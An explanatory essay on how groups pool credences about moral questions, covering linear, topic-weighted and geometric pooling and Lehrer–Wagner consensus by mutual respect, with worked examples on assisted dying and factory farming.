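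The proof in Wagner's lecture relies mainly on the fact that probabilities sum to 1. Let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be the formulas that turn the respondents' credences in three worlds into pooled credences. If everyone gives a world 0, its pooled credence must be 0. By eventwise independence it depends only on those zeros, and a group whose members all hold the same credences, including that 0, has to keep them. Now let X be the list of everyone's credences in world 1 and Y the list for world 2, and let world 3 take the remainder. The pooled credences must sum to 1:

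f₁(X) + f₂(Y) + f₃(1 − X − Y) = 1.

Suppose everyone then moves their whole credence in world 1 to world 2. World 1 drops out, and

f₂(X + Y) + f₃(1 − X − Y) = 1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives f₂(X + Y) = f₁(X) + f₂(Y). Setting Y = 0 gives f₂(X) = f₁(X), so the same formula f must apply to every world, and f(X + Y) = f(X) + f(Y).

The rest follows from this equation, known as Cauchy's equation. It splits the pooled credence into one contribution per person, so f(0.8, 0.2) = f(0.8, 0) + f(0, 0.2). It also makes Ana's contribution proportional to her credence at all fractions, so her contribution at 0.8 is eight times her contribution at 0.1. Because contributions are never negative, hers cannot fall as her credence rises. It must therefore be proportional to her credence at irrational values too. The constant of proportionality is her weight.

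The proof needs the third world to hold the remainder fixed while credence moves between the other two. If the only question is whether A is correct, averaging the log-odds also satisfies both requirements. For credences of 0.9 and 0.5, it gives 0.75, whereas linear pooling gives 0.7. The theorem therefore supports linear pooling over log-odds averaging only when there is a second question or a third option.

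Dropping unanimity preservation allows some odd rules. Aczél, Wagner and C. T. Ng proved in 1984 that the pool may then include a fixed opinion that no respondent supplied. An institution could give Ana and Ben weights of 0.4 each and give the remaining 0.2 to its founder's moral outlook. Some weights may also be negative. One of Wagner's examples, applied to Ana's four worlds, subtracts her credence in each world from 1 and divides the result by 3. The world she thinks most probable gets a pooled credence of 0.12, and the one she thinks least probable gets 0.32.

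Both requirements assume that everyone can put a number on every claim. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, drop that assumption and allow for people who cannot say which of two claims is more likely, as is common in ethics. Their basic condition is that if every member finds two claims equally likely, so does the group. Given further conditions of this kind and a technical assumption about the range of opinions, a finite group's opinion can be represented by adding up suitable representations of its members' opinions.

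### One question at a time

Because of eventwise independence, a group can answer ten yes-or-no questions with only ten averages, even though the questions create 1,024 worlds. McConway proved that this requirement is equivalent to the marginalization property, under which dropping questions before pooling gives the same answers to the remaining ones as dropping them afterwards. Ana and Ben arrive at 0.5 on factory farming whether or not they are also asked about assisted dying. Dietrich and List note that nobody can then influence the result by changing the agenda. For example, someone who wants deontology to look weak can't lower its pooled credence by splitting consequentialism into three theories, provided that each respondent's credence in deontology stays the same. But Fox and Clemen's experiments suggest that people's answers depend on how a list divides the options, so someone could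 still manipulate the result through the design of the questionnaire.

There is also a democratic argument for eventwise independence, which Dietrich and List describe as the idea that members' opinions on an issue should determine the group's opinion on it. In a referendum on assisted dying, for example, people's views on factory farming don't count. A member's other moral beliefs can still affect the pool through that member's credence on the issue. If Ben doubts that assisted dying is permissible because he believes that killing is always wrong, linear pooling counts that principle through the 0.2 he gives claim B. But it cannot use his principle to correct Ana's number if she accepts the principle too and has overlooked what follows from it. That seems fair, as she can speak for herself. A group that cares more about truth than fairness should have its members talk before it pools their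 credences.

The democratic argument is much less persuasive for claims that nobody would put to a vote. Dietrich and List ask why the group's probability for "snow or wind" should depend only on what members think of that combination, and not on what they think of snow and wind separately. Any full set of credences covers such combinations, so the requirement applies to them too.

People can also agree about a combination of claims while disagreeing about each claim, and such agreement means very little. Suppose a hospital may test a drug for assisted dying on monkeys only if assisted dying is permissible and testing drugs on monkeys is permissible too. Clara, a palliative-care doctor, gives the first claim 0.9 and the second 0.1. David, who has worked on animal ethics for decades, gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both regard the claims as unrelated, so both give the combination 0.09. Linear pooling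 also gives it 0.09, whatever the weights, even though Clara and David disagree sharply about both claims. The numbers come from *Confidence, consensus and aggregation* (Hill 2023), whose example is about two central bankers and the effects of an interest-rate rise. The economist Philippe Mongin named the problem "spurious unanimity".

One remedy is to give up eventwise independence for combinations. Dietrich and List (2013) propose that the group first pool its credences in "basic" claims and then let these constrain its credences in "derivative" ones. Under various assumptions, the group still has to pool the basic claims linearly. For Clara and David the basic claims are easy to identify, but often they aren't. Some people derive the wrongness of factory farming from a general principle about suffering. Others are surer about factory farming than about any principle, and accept only principles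 that condemn it. Calling either claim basic would favor one of these approaches over the other.

### More weight on some topics than on others

If the hospital trusts Clara more on assisted dying and David more on animals, it might give each a weight of 0.75 on their own subject and 0.25 on the other's. The pooled credences are then 0.7 that assisted dying is permissible and 0.7 that testing on monkeys is. Clara and David each have a credence of 0.09 that both are permissible, so the pooled credence in that claim is 0.09 whatever the weights. The credence that at least one is permissible must equal the sum of the two separate credences minus the credence in both, which is 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.09 = 1.31, and no credence can exceed 1. The proof of the characterization theorem shows that pooled credences are guaranteed to obey the laws of probability only if every claim is pooled with the same formula,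 and therefore the same weights.

Hill's reply is to stop averaging each claim separately. Each person's weight on a question reflects how confident they are about that subject, and the group adopts the coherent set of credences closest to everyone's answers overall. In the simplest version, it minimises the sum of the squared gaps between its credences and each person's, with each squared gap multiplied by that person's weight on the question. If nobody is very confident about the combined claim, the hospital can keep its 0.7 and 0.7. Its credence in both is 0.4, the lowest figure consistent with the other two and so the nearest to 0.09. If Clara and David never had a separate opinion on the combination and believed only that the claims are unrelated, the credence in both is 0.7 times 0.7, or 0.49. In a later version of the paper, *Confidence, aggregation and decision*, Hill (2026) presents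 this as the first probability rule that can properly accommodate people who know more about some issues than about others.

The rule no longer satisfies eventwise independence, so it loses its protection against agenda manipulation. If the group weights opinions on the combined claim very heavily, that claim keeps its credence of 0.09, and the two separate credences can add up to at most 1.09. If the separate questions are weighted equally, each credence falls from 0.7 to 0.545. Somebody who wants a lower credence in the permissibility of assisted dying could therefore press for the combined question to be included and insist that it matters. Hill also cites psychological research in which confident judgements are more often correct, but that research covers subjects with checkable answers. In ethics, the most confident person may be a fanatic. The rule suits a hospital that has good reasons,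 apart from Clara's and David's own confidence, for trusting each of them on a particular subject.

### Accuracy without an answer key

Another defence of averaging starts from accuracy. Pettigrew (2016), in *On the accuracy of group credences*, assumes that a group's credences are better the closer they are to the truth, and that the members agree on how to measure closeness. The measure must be one by which each person expects her own credences to do best, such as the quadratic penalty, which encourages honest forecasts. Pettigrew also assumes that a group cannot hold a set of credences if every member expects some other set to be more accurate.

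Suppose Ana and Ben consider giving each of the four worlds 0.25, which would keep A and B unrelated. Ana expects a total penalty of 0.750 over the four worlds. For the equal-weights linear pool, with 0.34, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.34, she expects about 0.718. Ben expects the same totals because his credences mirror hers. Both therefore prefer the linear pool, so by Pettigrew's second assumption the even spread cannot be the group's opinion. Pettigrew proves more generally that for any credences that are not a weighted average of the members' own, there is some weighted average that all members expect to be more accurate. If the credences are a weighted average, then for every alternative, at least one member expects it to be less accurate.

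The conclusion leaves the weights open, so for claim A alone it only rules out pooled credences below 0.2 or above 0.8. The group must also respect unanimous agreement only when it is about which credences are more accurate. For example, three people with credences of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 all reject 0.21 as the probability, but 0.21 is still an acceptable group credence.

The argument works even though nobody can check Ana's and Ben's credences against the moral truth, because it uses only the penalty each member expects, which Ana can work out from her own credences. It also works if moral truths are necessary, since her expectation covers the ways morality might be for all she knows. But it matters whether there is a moral truth at all. If moral judgements express attitudes that cannot be true or false, the credences have nothing to be close to. If what is true for Ana differs from what is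 true for Ben, they expect different things when they say that a pool is accurate.

The assumption of a shared measure is also stronger in ethics than in climate science. Ana may think that an error about animals matters ten times as much as an error about assisted dying, because so many animals are involved, while Ben may think the opposite. They would then disagree about which pool is more accurate overall, even if they agreed on every credence. Their shared preference for the linear pool over the even spread is also open to question. Ana likes the linear pool partly because it raises the credence that A and B are both correct from 0.25 to 0.34, and Ben likes it partly because it raises the credence that both are incorrect by the same amount. This seems similar to Clara and David's agreement about the monkeys, so anyone who thinks the hospital should ignore that agreement has a reason to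 doubt Pettigrew's second assumption.

Pettigrew intends the accuracy argument for groups that want to summarize their members' opinions, not everything the members jointly know. Suppose two historians have each found half of the proof of a theory in different archives, and each thinks the other half is probably missing. Both have low credence in the theory, so any average of their credences is low, even though together they could prove it. If they share their findings before averaging, the average is high. Moral evidence can be divided among people in the same way, so a group seeking moral truth should apply the accuracy argument to the credences its members hold after exchanging reasons.

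### The pool as a lottery

The linear formula can also describe a lottery over whose opinion to adopt. If the group draws one name, Ana's with probability 0.75 and Ben's with 0.25, its credence in A averages 0.65 over many draws. With equal weights, the pooled credence is the expected credence of a randomly chosen respondent, which makes it a natural summary for a survey.

An observer who thinks that either Ana or Ben has judged the arguments correctly can treat the weights as her own credences about which of them has. Pettigrew compares the weights to credences about a trick coin that lands heads either 20 or 80 per cent of the time. Someone who finds the two possibilities equally likely should have a credence of 0.5 in heads, the average of 0.2 and 0.8. If new arguments make Ana look like the better judge, the weights should change, so a group that keeps them fixed may get different results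 depending on whether it pools before or after hearing the arguments.

This reading gives the weights a clear meaning, which they often lack. Genest and McConway (1990), in *Allocating the weights in the linear opinion pool*, reviewed some interpretations that others had proposed. *An interpretation of weights in linear opinion pooling* criticises the common view that a weight expresses trust, and instead relates it to beliefs about how well a person's judgement tracks the truth. But the lottery reading also assumes that one respondent's credences are exactly right to adopt. For the two people who reached 0.9 on separate evidence, every draw returns 0.9, although their combined evidence supports a higher figure.

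A group that really drew lots would also act differently from one that used the average. Suppose the canteen can serve factory-farmed chicken, free-range chicken or lentils, and Ana and Ben agree on how bad each choice would be if A were correct and if it were not.

| Option | If A is correct | If A is incorrect | Ana expects | Ben expects | Pool of 0.5 expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory-farmed chicken | −10 | 0 | −8 | −2 | −5 |
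| Free-range chicken | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Lentils | 0 | −10 | −2 | −8 | −5 |

If the canteen draws a name and does what that person thinks best, it serves lentils half the time and factory-farmed chicken the other half. If it maximises expected choiceworthiness with the pooled credence of 0.5, it always serves free-range chicken, which is neither person's first choice. But before the draw, Ana and Ben each expect −5 from the lottery and −3 from free-range chicken, so both should prefer acting on the average.

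## Setting weights by how much respondents trust one another

One way to set the weights in linear pooling is to ask the respondents. Each person says how much weight each member of the group, including herself, deserves on the question, and then replaces her credence with the average of the group's credences under those weights. If the group still disagrees, everyone repeats the step.

The social psychologist John French used this arithmetic in 1956 to describe power. Wagner (1978) explains in *Consensus through respect* that French's numbers measure how strongly one person can influence another, who may not know the numbers or may resent them. In the philosopher Keith Lehrer's version, people freely give weight to others out of respect for their expertise. DeGroot showed that the method works for single estimates as well as for probabilities, so a group could use it to agree on how many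 hens' suffering is as bad as one pig's. In *Consensus and Philosophical Issues*, the opening chapter of *Rational Consensus in Science and Society*, Lehrer and Wagner (1981) use the method to find consensual probabilities, utilities and weights, and apply it to democracy and justice as well as science.

### A worked example

Suppose Eva, Farid and Grace sit on a hospital's ethics committee and have credences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in claim B, that assisted dying on request is permissible. Each row of the table shows the weights one member gives and then that member's credence after each round.

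| | To Eva | To Farid | To Grace | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.616 | 0.581 | 0.556 |
| Farid | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.552 | 0.555 | 0.556 |
| Grace | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.456 | 0.510 | 0.556 |

Eva's credence after the first round is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.70. In the second round she applies the same weights to the three updated credences, 0.70, 0.54 and 0.34. The gap between the highest and lowest credence shrinks from 0.8 to 0.36, 0.16 and 0.07 over the first three rounds, and in the limit all three people hold a credence of 5/9.

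The limit is a linear pool of the original credences, and its weights can be found without going through the rounds. Let a, b and c be the final weights of Eva, Farid and Grace. Another round must leave them unchanged, so each person's final weight is the average of the weights that person receives, with the givers counted by their own final weights:

a = 0.6a + 0.2b + 0.1c

b = 0.3a + 0.7b + 0.4c

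c = 0.1a + 0.1b + 0.5c

The third equation gives 5c = a + b, and since the weights sum to 1, c = 1/6 = 6/36. The first gives 4a = 2b + c, and substituting c = 1/6 and b = 5/6 − a gives a = 11/36 and b = 19/36. The pooled credence is (11 × 0.9 + 19 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.1)/36 = 20/36 = 5/9. The average with these weights stays 5/9 after every round, including the first, when the credences are 0.70, 0.54 and 0.34. So once all three respondents hold the same credence, it must be 5/9.

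Lehrer and Wagner (1983), in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue*, regard such weights as the group's collective judgement of each member's expertise. Farid gets the largest weight because the others trust him most. But the weights also depend on how much people trust themselves. If Eva cuts the total weight she gives the others from 0.4 to 0.1, split in the same proportions, her final weight rises from 0.31 to 0.64 and the pooled credence from 0.56 to 0.72, although only her trust in herself has increased. A committee can prevent this by giving everybody the same weight on their own opinion and asking only how to divide the rest. With the original answers, that changes the final weights to about 0.34, 0.44 and 0.23 and the pooled credence to 0.54. Eva could still gain a little by giving more weight to whoever trusts her most.

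The final weights are equal whenever the weights each person receives add up to 1, even if nobody treats the others as equals. With rows of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), everyone trusts their own judgement most, but the committee still ends at the plain average of 0.5. In *Consensual decision-making among epistemic peers*, Hartmann, Martini and Sprenger (2009) define what it means in this model for people to treat one another as peers, and prove a theorem that supports equal weights for those who do.

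In the doctoral thesis *Consensus and Disagreement in Small Committees*, Martini (2011) considers the method practical only for small groups, because everyone has to assess everyone else. A committee of ten must supply 100 weights, and a survey of a thousand people would need a million.

### When the credences converge

Lehrer and Wagner's condition for agreement, which Martini quotes, requires a chain of positive respect from each member to every other, and at least one member who gives some weight to himself. A chain can be indirect. If Eva had given Grace no weight, Grace would still have influenced her through Farid.

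The second part excludes cases where credences cycle forever. If Ana starts at 0.8, Ben starts at 0.2, and each gives the other a weight of 1, they swap credences at every update.

The first part is a more serious obstacle in ethics, where opposing camps may have no respect for each other's judgement. In the next example, Ana and a friend give no weight to Ben and his friend, who give none to them. The weights are Martini's, and the credences are in claim A, that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong.

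| | To Ana | To her friend | To Ben | To his friend | Start | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| Ana's friend | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.86 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| Ben's friend | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

Everyone within a camp ends up agreeing, with final weights of 0.4 and 0.6 in the first camp and 1/7 and 6/7 in the second. But the two camps never agree with each other, no matter how many rounds there are. Ana and Ben end up further apart than they began, because each has a friend with a more extreme opinion.

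Now suppose Ana takes 0.01 from the weight she gives herself and gives it to Ben, who still ignores her. All four then end at 0.11, because Ana's camp moves towards Ben's without influencing it. Closing half the gap takes about 175 rounds, so no real committee would see this happen. Still, the rule is unattractive because the side willing to listen a little ends up with the other side's opinion, however good its own arguments are. The group also agrees without meeting Lehrer and Wagner's condition, which guarantees both agreement and a positive final weight for everyone.

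### Is it irrational not to move?

In 1976 Lehrer concluded from the mathematics that when experts continue to disagree, they must have exchanged their information incompletely, be dogmatic, or have failed to grasp the mathematical implications of their situation. By his reasoning, Eva has accepted that her opinion should depend partly on Farid's and Grace's, because she gives them positive weight. If she stays at 0.9, she is treating their weights as zero, which contradicts her own assessment. The same is true of the others, and again after every round in which they still differ.

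The argument depends on what it means to respect someone's judgement. Eva may think highly of Grace without agreeing that Grace's number should make up a tenth of her own. Thomas Kelly's early view, as Elkin and Pettigrew describe it, was that when peers disagree, their two verdicts cancel out and each should go back to the evidence. On this view, Eva can respect Grace and stay at 0.9 if the arguments support it. Even if Eva should move, as Kelly's later view sometimes requires, it does not follow that she should move to a weighted average, or do so repeatedly.

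Bradley (2007), in *Reaching a consensus*, argues that people who learn from one another by Bayesian updating may reach results that conflict with the constraints that aggregation theory usually puts on group opinion. Under Lehrer's procedure, for example, the two people who reached 0.9 on separate evidence would both stay at 0.9 instead of becoming more confident.

Lehrer's proof also raises a political worry. If all reasonable people of good will and patience eventually agree, anyone who doesn't must be unreasonable, ill-willed or impatient. *Consensus interruptus* (2001) tries to undermine the proof to deny communitarians this excuse for intolerance. The worry is real for moral questions. An abolitionist in an assembly of slave owners might have respected his colleagues' learning and honesty, and under the procedure he would have had to move most of the way towards their view.

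Lehrer can reply that the abolitionist was free to give the slave owners no weight on this question, and that the theorem applies only to people who grant respect. This is correct, but it makes the conclusion much weaker. People must accept the result if they accept that their respect should work like a weight in repeated averaging, and the mathematics gives them no reason to accept that premise.

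### What the later rounds mean

In the first round, Eva hears what her colleagues think and adjusts her credence. In the second round, she moves from 0.70 to 0.616 although nobody has offered a new argument. The only new information is that Farid and Grace have changed their minds, partly because of her. If she has already taken their opinions into account, doing so again seems to count the same evidence twice.

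Eva also uses the same weights in every round. Wolitzky's MIT lecture *The DeGroot Learning Model* (2022) presents the procedure as a model of how people in a network influence one another, and constant weights are a natural simplification for that purpose. They are harder to defend as a rule for how people ought to think. If Eva discovers that Grace gives claim B a credence of only 0.1, she could respond by moving her own credence towards Grace's or by trusting Grace less, but the procedure allows only the first.

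One reply is that the later rounds bring in other people's judgements of expertise. Eva gives Grace a weight of 0.1, but she also trusts Farid, who gives Grace 0.1, and Grace, who gives herself 0.5. Averaging these three weights by how much Eva trusts each person, including herself, gives 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14, which is the weight of Grace's original credence in Eva's opinion after two rounds. The third round adds what the people Eva trusts think about whose judgements of expertise to trust, and so on.

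This makes sense of the second round, but the weights should probably differ from round to round, since someone with poor moral judgement may be good at recognising wise people, or the reverse. Lehrer and Wagner have an extended model in which the weights may change, but the committee would have to supply them. Hardly anyone has an opinion on how good Farid is at judging who is good at judging moral experts, let alone on the levels above that. The higher levels also count for more than they should, since people surely get worse at such assessments as the assessments become more remote. This matters a great deal when there is little trust between two camps, but not much in the example, where the credences are within 0.07 of one another after three rounds.

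The other reply is to drop the claim that people reason through the rounds. Martini reports that Wagner, many years after the book, came to see the model as an advanced way to aggregate opinions, not as a way for individuals to update them. The rounds are then just a calculation that turns nine assessments into three weights. One could also average the weights each person receives, which gives 0.30, 0.47 and 0.23 and a pooled credence of 0.53. The iterated version gives more weight to the assessments of trusted people, but Eva can exploit it by trusting herself more. If the result is a calculated compromise, though, Lehrer's charge that people who keep their own opinions are irrational no longer applies.

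### Respect or agreement

Lehrer and Wagner discuss several ways to set the weights, which Martini summarises. For weather forecasters, the weights can be derived from past errors. In other cases statistical theory determines the best weights. Where there is neither a statistical model nor a track record, they write, "the choice of weights becomes a subjective enterprise". Fundamental moral questions all fall into this last category.

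The danger is that Eva will simply give more weight to people who agree with her. Regan, Colyvan and Markovchick-Nicholls (2006) deliberately assigned weights this way when they applied the model to a Californian project to select urban open spaces for conservation, in which a group had to rank criteria such as biodiversity, recreation and environmental risk. Martini explains that they thought it infeasible to ask everyone for weights, because participants might manipulate them, would struggle to express respect as a number, and might quarrel over the answers. Instead, they gave each pair of people a score of 1 minus the difference between their two opinions, then divided each person's scores by their total.

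For the committee, this method gives Eva's row as 1, 0.6 and 0.2 divided by 1.8, or about 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11, which is close to the weights she chose. Grace's row has the same numbers in reverse order, and Farid gives himself 0.45 and the others 0.27 each. The final weights are 0.31 for Eva, 0.38 for Farid and 0.31 for Grace, so the method favours the person with the middle opinion. This may be a sensible way to reach a ranking that everyone can accept. But the weights contain no information beyond the opinions themselves, and holding the middle opinion on a committee is no sign of being right about assisted dying.

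Respect on moral matters can rest on more than agreement, though. Eva might have noticed that Grace states opposing arguments fairly, knows what dying patients go through, and has changed her mind when someone pointed out an inconsistency. Eva may also remember cases on which she had no opinion until Grace persuaded her. A committee can encourage this kind of assessment by collecting the weights before anyone reveals a credence. But these qualities show at most that Grace reasons well from her starting points. If Grace starts from the principle that life is never ours to end, and Eva thinks that principle is mistaken, Eva has a reason to give Grace's conclusion less weight however well Grace reasons.

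### Listening only to people nearby

The economists and modellers of opinion dynamics who study how groups split usually let trust depend on agreement. The best-known example is the "bounded confidence" model that Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause published in 2002. In each round, everyone adopts the plain average of all opinions within a fixed distance ε of their own, which always include their own. If I(i) is the set of people whose current opinion lies within ε of person i's, the new opinion is

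xᵢ(t + 1) = the sum of xⱼ(t) over all j in I(i), divided by the number of people in I(i).

People's weights therefore change as opinions move. Suppose seven people have credences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in claim A, and ε is 0.2. In the first round, the person at 0.7 moves to 0.725, because she listens to the two people above her as well as to the one at 0.5. She is now more than 0.2 away from the person at 0.5. After the second round there are three groups, at 0.775, 0.5 and 0.225, and nobody moves again. The person at 0.5, who at first listened to people on both sides, is alone in the middle group. If ε is 0.25, all seven reach 0.5 in the seventh round.

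Martini reports that such groups always settle on one or more opinions after finitely many rounds. In a 2005 follow-up paper, Hegselmann and Krause also tried geometric, harmonic and other averages, and the opinions stabilised in each case. Martini takes this as a challenge to the idea that rational people must update as Lehrer and Wagner propose, since other kinds of averaging can also bring a group to agreement.

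Bounded confidence seems to describe moral debate more realistically than constant weights do. But it is a flawed way to set weights, because the outcome can depend entirely on a threshold that nobody has a moral reason to set at 0.20 or at 0.25.

### When there is no fact to be right about

Martini notes that the model can also represent consensus on non-factual matters. The weights can then express how much each person wants to accommodate the others, rather than how much expertise the others have. Suppose three friends are choosing a restaurant, and each cares partly about the food and partly about the others' enjoyment. It is natural for them to average their preferences, and to do so repeatedly, since they still want to agree after one round. If one friend keeps most of the weight for herself, the others may conclude that the choice matters more to her and let her have her way.

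This answers several of the objections, but it suits preferences better than moral credences. Eva's wish to accommodate Grace is a reason to support a hospital guideline that Grace can accept. It is not evidence about whether assisted dying is permissible, so it should not change Eva's credence of 0.9. Non-cognitivists may find the distinction less sharp. But Grace's stubbornness counts in her favour among the friends, and even non-cognitivists would probably hesitate to allow that, because the weights are the same whether she is stubborn out of conviction, habit or indifference to everyone else.

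## Averaging on a logarithmic scale: geometric pooling

Lehrer and Wagner's method ends in a weighted average of the credences themselves. Geometric pooling averages their logarithms. The calculation has two steps. For each moral world, the group raises every respondent's credence to the power of that person's weight and multiplies the results, which gives the weighted geometric mean. It then divides each mean by the sum of all the means, so that the pooled credences add up to 1. For a world x,

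G(x) = P₁(x)^w₁ × P₂(x)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ

P(x) = G(x) / (sum of G over all the worlds).

The pooled credence in a claim is the sum of the pooled credences in the worlds where it is true. With weights of 0.75 for Ana and 0.25 for Ben, the pooled credences in the four worlds are as follows.

| Moral world | Ana | Ben | Geometric mean | Geometric pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct, B correct | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
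| A correct, B incorrect | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| A incorrect, B correct | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| A incorrect, B incorrect | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

The means add up to 0.72, so the second step divides each by 0.72. Claim A gets a credence of 0.67, compared with 0.65 under linear pooling. Ana and Ben both give 0.16 to two of the worlds, and these rise to 0.22 because disagreement about the other two worlds lowers their means.

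Some authors call this rule logarithmic or log-linear pooling. The calculation is the same, since the logarithm of G(x) is the weighted average of the logarithms of the credences, and rescaling only subtracts the same constant from the logarithm for every world. For a single yes-or-no claim the constant cancels, so the rule takes the weighted average of the log-odds. Ana's log-odds on A are 1.39 and Ben's are −1.39, so the weighted average is 0.69. That corresponds to odds of 2 and a credence of 0.67, as in the table.

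People sometimes take the geometric mean of the probabilities of one claim without rescaling it. Elkin and Pettigrew illustrate the problem with three epidemiologists whose credences that polio will be gone are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. The geometric mean of these credences is 0.438, and the geometric mean of their credences that polio will still be around is 0.458, so the two means sum to only 0.896. The pooled probability that polio will be gone therefore depends on which claim is pooled. It is 0.438 if calculated directly, but 0.542 if calculated by subtracting 0.458 from 1. Dividing each mean by their sum gives 0.489 either way.

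Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) prove in *Every pooling rule has its world* that, with two equally weighted respondents, linear and geometric pooling always put a yes-or-no claim on the same side of 0.5. With three, the two rules can put it on opposite sides. For example, if the credences are 0.01, 0.8 and 0.8, linear pooling gives 0.54 and geometric pooling gives 0.35.

### Ninety-five people against five

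Suppose a hundred people with equal weights consider the claim that killing insects for convenience is gravely wrong. Ninety-five give it a credence of 0.001, and five give it 0.9. The linear pool is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.9, or about 0.046. The geometric pool averages the log-odds, which are −6.91 for the majority and 2.20 for the minority. Their weighted average is −6.45, a credence of about 0.0016. The linear result is about 29 times as high.

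The five people contribute 0.045 of the linear pool's 0.046. If the other ninety-five lowered their credence to one in 100,000, the linear pool would only fall to 0.045, but the geometric pool would fall to 0.00002. The majority is more extreme on the logarithmic scale, where its credence of 0.001 is about three times as far from 0.5 as the minority's 0.9. The geometric pool would reach 0.5 only if at least seventy-six of the hundred people held a credence of 0.9, while the linear pool would need fifty-six.

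Which figure is better depends on what the credences are evidence of. Tammet and colleagues show that averaging is correct when only one of several alternative cases applies, which fits the lottery reading of the weights. On that reading, an observer who gives the minority a 5 per cent chance of being right should settle on about 0.046. This allows for the possibility that a few people have noticed something nearly everyone else overlooks, as the early opponents of slavery did. But linear pooling gives the same 0.046 to any cruel doctrine that five people in a hundred hold just as confidently.

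The case for 0.0016 is that very low credences may rest on very strong evidence. In *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), the computer scientists Neyman and Roughgarden consider one expert who reports 0.1 per cent and another who reports 50 per cent. The geometric pool is about 3 per cent and the linear pool about 25. They find the lower figure sensible if the experts are calibrated, meaning that events they call 0.1 per cent likely happen about once in a thousand times. A calibrated expert must have strong evidence to report 0.1 per cent, whereas the expert who reports 50 per cent has none either way.

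Nobody can check this for insects. Most of the ninety-five have probably never thought much about the question, and their 0.001 may mean only "obviously not". If they had expressed the same feeling as 0.01, the geometric pool would have been 0.014, about nine times as high, while the linear pool would have risen only from 0.046 to 0.055. The geometric result thus depends heavily on a choice of decimal places that the respondents may have made without thinking.

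Geometric pooling favours whichever group has the more extreme credences, whether that group is a majority or a minority. If ninety-five people give a claim 0.5 and five give it one in a million, the geometric pool is 0.33 and the linear pool 0.475. A confident minority therefore has more influence under geometric pooling than under linear pooling when the majority is undecided, and less when the majority firmly rejects its view.

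Tammet and colleagues also describe cases in which geometric pooling is exactly right. In one, two people who start from 0.5 have independent evidence, and each reports log-odds twice as large as their evidence justifies. If both should report odds of 4 but report 16, the geometric pool is 16, which is what their combined evidence supports. In a group of a hundred, however, everyone would have to exaggerate their log-odds a hundredfold for the pool to be right, so overconfidence can hardly justify the rule for a large survey.

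Two tests of an AI model each set it 20 tasks, and it fails 12 in one and 18 in the other. Each test yields a probability distribution over the model's failure rate. Geometric pooling averages the evidence, giving the distribution one would infer from 15 failures in 20 tasks, although the two tests together recorded 30 failures in 40. *Composite Bayesian inference* (Roche, 2019) notes that when the weights sum to 1, the rule implicitly assumes that the sources overlap as much as possible, and its results tend to be cautious. This assumption is often reasonable for moral opinions, because many people have heard the same few arguments. It would be a poor one for a nurse and a philosopher who reached the same view of assisted dying by different routes.

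### One respondent at zero

If one respondent gives a moral world a credence of 0, the geometric pool for that world is also 0. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the veto effect and counts the lack of a veto as a disadvantage of linear pooling. In that paper, a veto protects members from outcomes they detest. But a moral credence is an opinion about what is correct, so vetoing a claim commits the whole group to denying it. If Ben gave claim A a credence of 0, the group would become permanently certain that eating factory-farmed meat is not wrong. If Ben gave it 0 and Ana gave it 1, both geometric means would be 0, and rescaling them to sum to 1 would require dividing 0 by 0. Tammet and colleagues note that a program that returns 0.5 here is following its own convention, not the pooling rule.

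Vetoes can also leave the group with an option that nobody supports. Suppose a convinced utilitarian gives 0.98 to utilitarianism, 0.02 to virtue ethics (which starts from what a person of good character would do) and 0 to a duty-based theory. A convinced follower of Kant gives 0 to utilitarianism, 0.02 to virtue ethics and 0.98 to the duty-based theory. Each vetoes the other's theory, so the geometric pool gives virtue ethics a credence of 1, though both thought it very unlikely.

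*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) avoids the problem by defining the rule only for respondents who give every option more than 0. In practice, analysts replace zeros with a small number. The table shows the effect of doing this when the amount added is subtracted from each respondent's credence in their favourite theory.

| Floor | Utilitarianism | Duty-based theory | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
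| 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 0.0001 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The linear pool gives virtue ethics 0.02 in every row. Neyman and Roughgarden consider a similar shift towards a third option reasonable when each expert has strong evidence against one of the other two. The utilitarian and the Kantian may have such evidence, but an analyst who picks a floor of 0.001 does not know how strong it is, and the choice of floor determines how far virtue ethics rises.

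Other remedies are no less arbitrary. Excluding people who answer 0 would leave out sincere religious believers, among others. Treating a 0 as "no opinion" turns a firm rejection into an abstention. The analyst could also mix a small share of the group's linear pool into everybody's credences, but would have to choose the share. A floor at least limits deliberate exaggeration. Without one, if a hundred people give a claim 0.5 and one of them changes to a number with thirty zeros after the decimal point, the geometric pool falls to about 0.33. The same person can lower the linear pool by at most 0.005. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the unlimited effect of a single unreliable source as one of its main objections to the logarithmic scale. A careful analyst would run the calculation with several floors and distrust the result if it changes much.

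### Splitting a theory in two

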